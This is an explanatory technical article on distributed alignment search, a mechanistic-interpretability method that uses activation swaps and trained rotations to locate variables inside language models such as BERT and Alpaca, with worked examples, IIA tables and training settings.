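# How distributed alignment search locates variables inside language models

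## Swapping activations between two inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for locating a variable inside a trained neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced DAS and applied it to a small network and to BERT, an early language model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger et al., 2023) extended it to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters.

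A language model that has to answer whether a price is above a limit may represent "above the limit" internally as a yes-or-no value before it answers. DAS looks for a small set of directions in the model's internal state that carries this value. It tests their causal effect by copying the part of the state along those directions from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the directions carry the value, the second run's answer should match the copied value. Researchers were swapping internal states between runs before DAS existed, and DAS is hard to understand without knowing how that works.

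### Activations and projections

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then refines step by step. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Alpaca has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, which the DAS literature usually calls neurons.

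The activations at one token position across layers form the residual stream, the model's running state for that token. Information moves between positions through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. A change at one site (a layer and a token position) can therefore affect only higher layers, at that position and later ones.

An experimenter can swap a whole activation or only the part that lies in a subspace, and computes that part by projection. For example, if the activation is h = (3, 1) and the subspace is given by a direction of length one, u = (0.6, 0.8), the amount of h along u is the dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The projection of h onto u is 2.6 × u = (1.56, 2.08), and the remainder, (1.44, −1.08), is perpendicular to u.

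A second run produces the activation (1, 4). Its amount along u is 3.8 and its projection is (2.28, 3.04). Adding this projection to the first run's remainder gives (3.72, 1.96). The new vector has the second run's component along u and the first run's component in the perpendicular direction. Both of its numbers differ from the first run's, although the exchange changed only the component along u. With k perpendicular directions, the projection is the sum of the k separate projections. Exchanging projections in this way is called a subspace interchange, and it is the central operation in DAS.

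### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention needs two prompts. The base input is the one whose run the experimenter changes, and the source input supplies the new values. With a pair of landmarks the procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation at the chosen site. The model continues with "Paris".
2. Run it on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", and check that it continues with "Rome".
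3. Run the base input again, overwrite the activation at the site with the stored one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the third run ends in "Paris", the activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the two landmarks. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, moving the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the same layer of a Colosseum prompt changed the prediction from Rome to Paris. This version, whole-state patching, replaces the entire activation and requires no training. Much of the literature uses the name "activation patching", and some authors call the base the "target" or "destination".

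Swapping activations between two prompts can only reveal how the model processes what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with variations on the Colosseum prompt. A source prompt about the Louvre traces the landmark, an Italian translation traces the language, and a change from "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which attribute the model looks up. A swap that leaves the output unchanged doesn't rule out that the copied component matters, because if the output depends on two components jointly, copying only one may not change it.

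An older way to test a component is to erase its activation by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. An activation encodes many facts at once (that the text is English, that it concerns a building, which building), and erasing it does damage if any of them matters. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that erasure tends to push the network further from its normal states than a swap does. More importantly for DAS, a hypothesis tested with a swap must predict a particular new answer, not just a worse one, so it can fail in many more ways.

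### When the network and an algorithm agree

An experimenter needs an explicit hypothesis about the computation to predict the new answer in general. This hypothesis is called the high-level causal model, and it is a small algorithm with named variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z.

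Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm normally returns 6 for the base. If S is set to its source value, 9, while z stays at 3, the algorithm returns 12, which is the counterfactual label. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the network, at the site where S is thought to be represented. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would suggest that the site plays no part, and 15 would suggest that it already holds the full sum.

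An alignment specifies where S supposedly sits in the network. It assigns a part of the network to each variable and supplies a function, usually written τ, that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable. We can then compute the effect of an intervention in two ways. One is to intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm with both. If the two methods give the same values for every input and every intervention that has a translation, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that the field still has several competing formal definitions, but the definitions share this consistency condition.

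The theory gives another reason to copy activations from another input rather than erase them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines τ for an intermediate variable only on states that some actual input produces. A vector of zeros is usually not one of these states, in which case it corresponds to no value of S and we can't use the algorithm to predict its effect.

Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the share on which they do. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For N pairs of a base b and a source s, and one variable Z:

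IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[ τ(network's output on b after the swap from s) = algorithm's output on b with Z set to its value on s ]

The bracket counts 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Here are five pairs for the variable S, with outputs from an imaginary network:

| Base | Source | Counterfactual label | Network after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | yes |
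| (2, 2, 1) | (0, 3, 5) | 4 | 4 | yes |
| (5, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 7) | 4 | 6 | no |
| (3, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 8) | 7 | 7 | yes |
| (0, 4, 2) | (6, 1, 1) | 9 | 9 | yes |

Four matches out of five give an IIA of 0.8. The swap had no effect in the third row, since 6 is the answer to the unaltered base. The fourth row would match even if the swap were made at an irrelevant site, because x + y equals 4 in both inputs. Without that row, the score is three out of four. Geiger and colleagues called a pair "impactful" only if the intervention changes the algorithm's output. Tasks with yes-or-no answers have many pairs that are not impactful. In the Alpaca experiments, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 with a random rotation in place of a trained one, so an IIA should always be reported with such a baseline.

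### The searches of 2020 to 2022

An experimenter still has to find out where to look, and the first studies tried candidate locations one after another. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested individual neurons and attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) in GPT-2 and similar models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They kept the nurse prompt, set one component to its value under "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. This method ranks components by influence but doesn't match them to the variables of an algorithm.

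Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) attempted the matching in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Their BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and their variable was the relation between the two words ("elms" and "trees", for example). They narrowed the search to 36 sites, three tokens in each of twelve layers, but could run the full test at only one, which took about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples. The network and the algorithm agreed throughout several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of 2,678 examples. The researchers suspected that whole vectors might be too coarse a unit. A year later, Geiger and colleagues called a test of every location intractable and chose a shortlist for each variable by hand.

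Splitting the vectors into groups of neurons greatly increases the number of candidates. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,535 possible groups for a single variable, and about 43 million ways to assign two variables to separate groups. BERT has 768 neurons per activation, which allow more than 10²³⁰ groups for one variable. Each candidate needs its own set of swaps. If the search finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the search was too short.

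More computing power would not have rescued the approach, because it also assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the problem in the DAS paper with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

H₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

H₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers True when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm stores the first input as P and the second as Q, and returns "P and Q". To test P, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. P from the source and Q from the base are both 1, so the counterfactual label is True.

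The hidden neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Copying H₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False. Copying H₂ alone gives 0.94, which also produces False. Copying both works for this pair, but only because it reproduces the source run. With (1, 0) as the source, the label is still True, but copying both returns False. These are the only groups of neurons to try, so an exhaustive search would reject an algorithm that the network actually implements.

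The variable lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the base has 0 and the source has 1. Exchanging that component changes the base's neurons to (0.60, 1.28), whose sum of 1.88 gives True. The same exchange gives the right label for all sixteen pairs of inputs. The two variables are rotated 20 degrees relative to the neurons, so each neuron contains some of both. Copying H₁ alone still gives the right label for fifteen of the sixteen pairs, an IIA of 0.94, so it is easy to overlook that this alignment is wrong.

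When DAS appeared, the question of how often real models mix variables in this way seemed more settled than it does now. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons inside a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, give as sparse a description as the learned features meant to replace them. DAS mostly works on the residual stream, where there is less theoretical reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. Some coordinates do stand out in practice, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. It seems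 safest to treat the neurons as one possible set of axes and use the swaps to test whether the variables line up with them.

The choice of axes mattered a great deal in the first trained network on which Geiger and colleagues tried this. The network received four objects and had to decide whether the first two stand in the same relation, equal or unequal, as the last two. The hypothesised algorithm had one variable for whether each pair was equal. In the first layer, a brute-force search over windows of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of 0.60. DAS, which trains a rotation by gradient descent instead of listing candidates, reached 1.00 in its best setting, though this was the best of three runs and was scored on the training pairs. Geiger and colleagues also built the neuron-based alignment closest to their learned rotation. It scored 0.73, so the brute-force search had missed a better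 grouping of neurons, but even that grouping scored well below the rotated directions.

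## Stating the hypothesis and building the input pairs

DAS trains on counterfactual labels, so the investigator has to write the high-level causal model before the search begins. What a high IIA means depends largely on this causal model and on the choice of input pairs.

### From a guess to labelled pairs

Suppose someone suspects that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, by carrying a one from the ones column to the tens column. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write this guess as a small program. It splits both numbers into digits, sets a variable called Carry to 1 if the ones digits add up to at least ten, and computes the answer from the digits and Carry. Turning the program into training data takes five steps:

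1. Check that the model does the task well. Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the benchmark's additions right.
2. Sample a base input, 17 + 25, and a source input, 30 + 47.
3. Run the program on the source and read off Carry, which is 0.
4. Run the program on the base with Carry set to 0. It returns 32 instead of 42, and 32 is the counterfactual label.
5. Discard the pair if the language model itself gets either sum wrong.

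The last step helps distinguish a wrong hypothesis from bad arithmetic. If the model answered 43 for 17 + 25 before the swap, a wrong output afterward could reflect either one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, filter their inputs for this reason. The hypothesis then describes the model only on inputs it answers correctly.

The program must also give a sensible output for every combination of values that sampling can produce. In the BERT experiment of the DAS paper, the variable was the relation between two words, and a random draw could have paired "car" with "tree", whose relation is unclear. Geiger and colleagues therefore drew replacements only from words more general or more specific than the original. Their equality network had 640,000 training pairs and Alpaca had 20,000, while the multiple-choice task in MIB has only about 100 examples.

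### What the pairs have to rule out

Two random additions have different carries about half the time. In the remaining pairs, swapping the carry leaves the answer unchanged, so even an irrelevant direction produces the expected answer. A good dataset still needs these pairs, because training only on pairs where the answer changes would do little to stop DAS from copying more than the variable.

The RAVEL task, which asks for the country, continent or language of a city, shows this danger. Exchanging the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to a question about the language. Mueller and colleagues use equal numbers of both kinds of question. Whole-state patching replaces every attribute of the city, and its score on the continent variable in Gemma-2 averaged 48% across layers, compared with 75% for DAS.

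A changed answer is still ambiguous if some second feature varies along with the variable. Multiple-choice questions make this easy to see. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give an example with four options labelled X, C, P and A, of which the second is correct, so the model answers C. The hypothesis is that a subspace carries the position of the correct option. It might instead carry the answer letter. The table gives the output to expect for three kinds of source:

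| Source differs in | Source's labels and answer | If the swap moves the position | If it moves the letter | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | X, C, P, A; answer A | A | A | C |
| Letters | K, B, Q, D; answer B | C | B | C |
| Both | K, B, Q, D; answer D | A | D | C |

When the two inputs in a pair differ in both position and letters, swapping the subspace gives a different answer depending on whether it holds the position, the letter, or neither. If only the position differs, a position subspace and a letter subspace give the same answer, and if only the letters differ, a position subspace can't be told apart from an irrelevant one.

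The same check is useful for any dataset. Besides random additions, MIB uses pairs such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, which keep the tens digits fixed so that a swap has fewer side effects. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a subspace that copied the source's entire answer would pass on this pair. It would fail on a pair like 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, where removing the carry gives 32 but the source's answer is 77.

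*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses tighter controls for the carry. In its four-digit problems, the preceding digit of the answer matches and the carry out of the target column stays the same. The label differs from the base's answer in exactly one digit, so a swap that has no effect scores zero. On 64 held-out pairs, the search reached only 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another, although the learned subspaces took up about half of the activation. These results are weak evidence for a carry variable at the sites tried, though the search may have missed an existing one.

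Even a carefully paired dataset can mislead if the inputs cover too few situations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to evaluate "(A and B) or C", with A, B and C each true half the time. At one site, DAS scored about 0.78 for the hypothesis that the site held the final answer. The swaps worked mostly among inputs where "A and B" was false, and for those inputs the final answer equals C. A site that carried only C would match the labels on 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.81. It would match whenever the source's C is true, and also whenever "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. If the dataset had contained only inputs with "A and B" false, the wrong hypothesis would have scored nearly perfectly.

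Testing rival algorithms on the same network is another safeguard. In the equality task, the algorithm with two equality variables fitted the first layer perfectly, while a rival that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 0.5. The gap was smaller in BERT, where a variable for the relation between the two words scored 1.00 and one for the identity of a single word reached 0.96. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the relation's subspace and found word identities there with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that what looked like a representation of the relation was a record of the two words.

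### The price-tagging study of Alpaca

Much of the 2023 study of Alpaca was about comparing rivals. Wu and colleagues first had to find a suitable task. They tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several models of the time and mostly struggled to find anything the models did well that also required an intermediate step. (This is much less of a problem now. Llama-3.1 8B, which is about the size of Alpaca, answers 93% of the easier grade-school science questions in MIB.)

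Wu and colleagues settled on a price-checking task. Each prompt gives a price, a lower limit and an upper limit, all between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and Alpaca has to answer "Yes" if the price lies between the limits and "No" otherwise. Alpaca made too many errors when the limits were very close together or very far apart, so they kept the difference between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars. On the remaining prompts, its accuracy was 0.85.

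They wrote four algorithms:

- Left Boundary stores whether the price is above the lower limit. The output step checks the upper limit.
- Left and Right Boundary stores two yes-or-no values, one for each limit, and answers "Yes" if both hold.
- Mid-point Distance stores the middle of the bracket and checks whether the price is within half a bracket's length of it.
- Bracket Identity stores the two limits together as an interval and checks whether the price falls inside.

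All four give the correct answer for every prompt, so comparing their answers can't tell them apart. They differ in which intermediate value can be exchanged. In the paper's example, the base has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The answer to both is "No".

Under Left Boundary, the stored value is false for the base and true for the source, since 9.50 is above 3.50. Setting it to true in the base leaves only the upper limit to check. The price of 1.50 is below 7.50, so the label is "Yes", an answer that neither prompt has on its own. Under Mid-point Distance, the base receives the source's mid-point, 6.00. The price is 4.50 away from it, which is more than half the base's bracket length, 2.50, so the label is "No". Bracket Identity also gives "No", because 1.50 lies outside 3.50 to 8.50. Changing the base price to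 8.00 reverses the predictions:

| Value taken from the source | Label for a base price of 1.50 | Label for a base price of 8.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | Yes | No |
| Below the upper limit | No | No |
| Mid-point | No | Yes |
| Whole bracket | No | Yes |

The midpoint and the whole bracket give the same labels here because both brackets are 5.00 wide. Only pairs with brackets of different widths can distinguish these two algorithms.

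Wu and colleagues searched seven layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) at the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They used Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size of the subspace with an adjustable mask. They ran every search with three random seeds and reported the best result. They argued that gradient descent can get stuck, and that the best run comes closest to the best attainable alignment.

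The highest IIA was 0.90 for Left Boundary and 0.86 for Left and Right Boundary, at or above the model's own accuracy. IIA can exceed that accuracy because a swap occasionally corrects an answer that the model would have got wrong. Mid-point Distance peaked at 0.70 and Bracket Identity at 0.72. These two scores count as failures because random rotations gave about 0.60 for the same algorithms, compared with 0.50 for the boundary checks. Bracket Identity covered roughly half the distance from its baseline to the task accuracy, while both boundary algorithms covered all of it.

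These figures are maxima over seeds, layers and tokens, so they probably overstate somewhat how well every hypothesis fits. The ranking is more reliable because all four algorithms were tested the same way. Two of them can pass without contradiction because Left Boundary is a coarser description of the same computation, with the upper-bound check done in the output step.

Bracket Identity failed in the stretch of tokens that Wu and colleagues searched, but the limits lie outside that stretch, earlier in the prompt than the price. Alpaca has to represent the limits somewhere, and exchanging those representations at the limits' own tokens would presumably work. The result suggests that by the time the model has processed the price, it carries forward the outcome of the comparisons more than the bracket itself.

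Several follow-up tests support the boundary account. A Left Boundary alignment trained on the bracket 5.49 to 8.49 reached 0.94 on that bracket and 0.95 on the unseen bracket 2.51 to 5.51. The alignment for both boundaries still reached 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences preceded the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" or "False". It reached 0.71 on prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, so the model may well use the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly miss the correct answer.

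Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a model with random weights. It found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, barely more than the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common label. These alignments scored 0 on all the follow-up tests.

### Declaring answers instead of writing an algorithm

IIA uses only the algorithm's output after the intervention. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis proposed specifying that output directly, in a method called Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI). The investigator lists the possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and writes a transport rule for how a swap should move the model between them, with the numbers coming from the frozen model.

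In the multiple-choice example, the question states that coconuts are brown and then asks for their colour. The list of answers, in the order of the options, is X, C, P, A. Say the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.85, gives 0.06, 0.82, 0.06 and 0.06. Muratore and Mathis call these four values the model's reading.

The source is another question, with labels K, B, Q and D, whose fourth option is correct. Suppose its reading is 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85. The transport rule here gives the base the source's reading position by position, so the target for the base puts 0.85 on its own fourth label, A. Training adjusts the subspace until exchanging it brings the base's reading close to this target. The investigator never has to specify which option is right or how the model finds it. For RAVEL, the base takes the source's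 reading if the prompt asks about the exchanged attribute and otherwise keeps its own.

The table gives the average IIA across layers, in percent, for four of the variables in MIB. The DAS figures are from the published benchmark.

| Variable | Gemma-2: random | DAS | PSI | Llama-3.1: random | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, simple questions | 33 | 77 | 76 | 33 | 77 | 80 |
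| Option position, science questions | 33 | 76 | 71 | 33 | 74 | 80 |
| Carry in addition | 26 | 31 | 38 | 26 | 54 | 52 |
| Continent of a city (RAVEL) | 61 | 75 | 68 | 62 | 75 | 64 |

PSI had more training data and more updates than the published DAS runs. When Muratore and Mathis equalised the training budget at one multiple-choice site, PSI scored 90.2 and DAS 91.7, which they consider on par. On the hardest pairs, where both the position and the letters differ, PSI scored 79.3 and DAS 85.6.

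Their experiments also suggest that a varied supply of sources matters more than hand-picked matches. At the same site, shuffling the pairing of sources and bases lowered the score by at most 1.3 points, while restricting the variety of sources lowered it by 5.6. Random pairs drawn from all 383 usable prompts scored 90.8, close to the 91.4 of the fully supervised setting. These results come from one task in one model, and the pool still contained all three kinds of source.

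The clearest gain is on questions for which nobody can write the algorithm. Muratore and Mathis trained on 2,241 science questions, including the roughly 20% that Gemma-2 answers incorrectly. On test pairs where the model gets the source question wrong, the swap with PSI transferred the model's own wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Correct answers are a poor training target for finding what the model represents on questions it gets wrong.

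Much of this depends on the model having a clear reading to copy, and on RAVEL it often doesn't. For the continent, the top answer on the list was right for only 43.8% of prompts. PSI also did worse than DAS on every variable in both models. The effort saved also varies. To list the two possible answers to 47 + 28 (75 with the carry and 65 without), the investigator has to know how a carry changes a sum.

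The price-tagging task shows another limit. Copying a reading works when the source's answer reveals the variable's value, as an option label reveals a position. In the worked pair, both readings are "No" and the correct label is "Yes", so no mixture of them could provide the target. PSI allows a separate query for the source's value and a table that gives the outcome for each combination of values. But for a variable like "above the lower limit", filling in that table would still mean writing most of the algorithm.

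## Training the subspace

Once the pairs are labelled, finding the subspace is an ordinary training problem. Gradient descent changes only the directions along which the swap takes place, while the language model's weights and the high-level causal model stay frozen.

### One training step

The investigator first fixes a site and a subspace dimension k. The search then starts from a random rotation R, an orthogonal matrix with as many rows and columns as the activation has numbers. For a base input, a source input and their counterfactual label y, one step of training runs as follows:

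1. Run the model on the source and store the activation at the site, h_s.
2. Run the model on the base as far as the site, which gives h_b.
3. Rotate both activations by computing R h_b and R h_s.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of R h_b with those of R h_s.
5. Rotate the result back with Rᵀ (the transpose of R), put it in the place of h_b, and let the remaining layers finish.
6. Compute the cross-entropy between the model's output and y.
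7. Adjust R to lower this loss.

Over N pairs the loss is

L(R) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(y | base, after the swap from the source)

If the swapped run gives "Rome" a probability of 0.2 when "Rome" is the label, the pair contributes 1.61 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it contributes only 0.11. Other differentiable losses would also work, but IIA would not because it changes only when an answer flips. A small change to R usually leaves IIA unchanged, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

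The model's layers are frozen, but the gradient still passes back from the output through every layer above the site to reach R. The layers below the site only supply the fixed vectors h_b and h_s.

### Two formulas for the same swap

Let M be a matrix with k ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and let I be the identity matrix. Steps 3 to 5 then amount to

h_new = Rᵀ [ (I − M) R h_b + M R h_s ]

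Since R is orthogonal, RᵀR = I, and multiplying out gives

h_new = h_b + RᵀMR (h_s − h_b)

M removes every row of R after the first k. If we write the surviving rows as the k columns of a narrow matrix P, then RᵀMR is the same as PPᵀ, and the swap becomes

h_new = h_b + PPᵀ (h_s − h_b)

In this form, the swap takes the difference between the two activations, keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and adds that part to the base activation. This is equivalent to the exchange of projections described earlier.

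The other rows of R have dropped out, so they don't need to be trained when we are looking for only one variable. In Alpaca, a full rotation has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. The low-rank form has 4,096 × k, which is 4,096 for a single direction and about 262,000 for 64 directions. Geiger and colleagues pointed out this reduction in the original DAS paper, although they trained full rotations in their own experiments.

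In the low-rank formula, the swap depends only on PPᵀ. Rotating the k directions within their subspace changes P but not PPᵀ. When k is greater than one, the search therefore cannot identify individual directions within the subspace, so we should not interpret the individual columns of P.

### Finding the angle in the AND network

The small AND network described earlier, whose weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, is a convenient test case. The table shows the earlier swap in both sets of coordinates. The base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1) and the label is True. The output is H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, and the rotation that undoes the 20-degree rotation has rows (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94).

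| Coordinates | Base | Source | Base after swapping the first coordinate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26, False |
| Rotated | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | +0.08, True |

The rotated coordinates are the two inputs, and rotating (1, 1) back gives the neuron values (0.60, 1.28). The low-rank formula gives the same values. Here P is the single column (0.94, 0.34), and the difference between the two activations is also (0.94, 0.34). That difference has a component of 1 along P, so the formula adds all of it to the base activation.

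Geiger and colleagues could write this rotation down because they had chosen the weights, but a search has to find the angle. If the search trains a direction P = (cos θ, sin θ), any θ between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the right label for all sixteen pairs of inputs, so a perfect IIA does not show that the search has found the true angle of 20 degrees.

Cross-entropy is lowest at one angle, but that angle need not be the true one. If we treat the output as the log-odds of True, the loss over the sixteen pairs is lowest near 10 degrees, where the pair in the table still comes out False and the IIA is 15 out of 16. When the network answers True, its output is only 0.08, barely above the threshold, so pushing other pairs further from the threshold can reduce the loss more than getting this one right. If we make all the outputs ten times as large, the minimum moves to about 16 degrees, and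 all sixteen pairs come out right. A real model's outputs are usually more decisive than this toy's, but it's still worth reporting IIA separately from the loss, and being careful about the exact direction when the model's outputs are close to the threshold.

### Keeping the directions orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step changes each entry of a matrix separately, so an orthogonal matrix would soon stop being orthogonal. The usual solution is to train a different set of numbers and compute an orthogonal matrix from them at every step. Geiger and colleagues used PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, whose documentation lists three ways to do this.

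The default for square matrices is the matrix exponential. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and computes Q = exp(A). Because Aᵀ = −A, the product QᵀQ equals exp(−A) exp(A), which is the identity. In two dimensions, A has one free number, t, and exp(A) rotates the axes by t radians, so t = 0.349 gives a rotation of 20 degrees. Gradient descent can change t freely, and exp(A) is always a rotation.

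The Cayley map, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, also produces an orthogonal matrix but uses a matrix inverse instead of the exponential. For the same t, it gives a rotation of 19.8 degrees. The third option multiplies a series of reflections, known as Householder reflectors, and is the default for real matrices that aren't square. According to PyTorch's documentation, the exponential and the Cayley map often converge in fewer steps than the reflectors but take longer to compute when the matrix is very thin. A low-rank P with 4,096 rows and one column is a matrix of this kind.

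Computing the exponential also takes a lot of memory, because it requires several copies of the matrix. For one token position in Alpaca, the search fits on a single A100 graphics processor. Rotating ten positions jointly would require a matrix with 40,960 rows and columns, or about 1.7 billion entries, which Wu and colleagues considered too large for that processor.

Keeping the matrix orthogonal stops the search from stretching the activation. Suppose the direction in the AND network had length 1.1 instead of 1. PPᵀ would then add 1.21 times the difference between source and base, and the output would rise from 0.08 to 0.35. The loss would fall although the direction had not improved, and the swap would exaggerate the value from the source run instead of copying it. An orthogonal matrix also has its transpose as its inverse, so rotating back takes little compute and leaves the coordinates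 outside the subspace exactly as they were in the base.

### Several variables at once

A full rotation is useful when the causal model has several variables. The first k₁ coordinates go to one variable, the next k₂ to another, and the rest stay with the base. Each variable can take its value from its own source:

h_new = h_b + P₁P₁ᵀ (h_s1 − h_b) + P₂P₂ᵀ (h_s2 − h_b)

P₁ and P₂ hold different rows of the same orthogonal matrix, so the subspaces are perpendicular and neither swap affects the other. In an example with the AND network, the base is (0, 0), the source for the first input is (1, 0) and the source for the second is (0, 1). The swaps change the rotated base from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the network outputs True, although it outputs False for each of the three input pairs alone.

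Geiger and colleagues trained on a random mix of examples. Some exchanged both variables, each from its own source, and others exchanged only one. The causal model for BERT had one variable for the relation between the two words and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 of the 768 dimensions assigned to each variable, the best of three runs reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 in layer 9 but 0.67 in layer 7.

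It seems better to treat the subspaces being perpendicular as an assumption, although Laird (2024) argues in the short explainer *Distributed Alignment Search* that they must be perpendicular because the variables are independent. Two variables can vary independently while the network stores them along directions 60 degrees apart, and then no rotation separates them exactly. Separate low-rank searches avoid the assumption, but the subspaces they find can overlap, so swapping both at once may fail even if swapping each alone works.

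### Software, settings and seeds

Much of this work uses pyvene, an open-source Python library for intervening on PyTorch models (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). It has one class for the full rotation (`RotatedSpaceIntervention`), one for the low-rank form (`LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention`) and one for Boundless DAS (`BoundlessRotatedSpaceIntervention`). The user specifies the layer, component, token position and number of directions, and the library stores the source activation and inserts the new activation.

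The tutorial *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) shows a minimal example with GPT-2. The base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the label is " Rome", including the leading space in GPT-2's token. The code swaps one direction in layer 8 and computes the gradient once, for this pair. The position is easy to get wrong when adapting the example, because a comment elsewhere in the tutorial describes location 3 as the third token. The library counts from zero, so location 3 is "Spain". An actual search also needs an optimizer, a loop over many pairs, and held-out pairs for the test.

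Training has become much smaller in scale since the first studies. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) trained a single direction with far fewer examples in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks for the Pythia family of language models. The table compares their settings with those of the 2023 searches. The update counts in the first three rows are calculated from the published batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data.

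| Model | Trained part | Pairs | Batch size | Updates | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network | Full rotation | 640,000 | 6,400 | up to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| BERT, word relation | Full rotation | 10,000 | 64 | about 780 | 0.002 |
| Alpaca | Full rotation and mask | 20,000 | 64 | about 940 | 0.001 |
| Pythia (CausalGym) | One direction | 400 | 4 | 100 | 0.005 |

CausalGym makes its 400 training pairs from 200 by adding a copy of each pair with base and source exchanged. This balances the labels and trains the direction to work both ways. The optimizer is Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The learning rate rises from zero over the first ten steps, then falls back to zero by the last step.

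With so few steps, the learning rate matters a great deal. Arora and colleagues measured this with the log odds-ratio, which records how far a swap shifts the odds from the base's answer to the source's. If the odds go from 9 to 1 for "is" to 9 to 1 for "are", they have changed by a factor of 81, and the logarithm of 81 is 4.4. For two of the smallest Pythia models, the averages over all tasks were:

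| Learning rate | 14 million parameters: step 25 | Step 99 | 70 million parameters: step 25 | Step 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 5.57 |
| 0.005 | 2.53 | 3.91 | 7.21 | 7.55 |
| 0.01 | 3.17 | 4.02 | 6.92 | 7.75 |

Earlier studies used a learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, the search in the smallest model ended with less than half the effect that a higher rate achieved. Someone who tried only the lower rate could easily conclude that the variable is barely present. It makes sense to plot the loss and check that it has levelled off before interpreting a low score.

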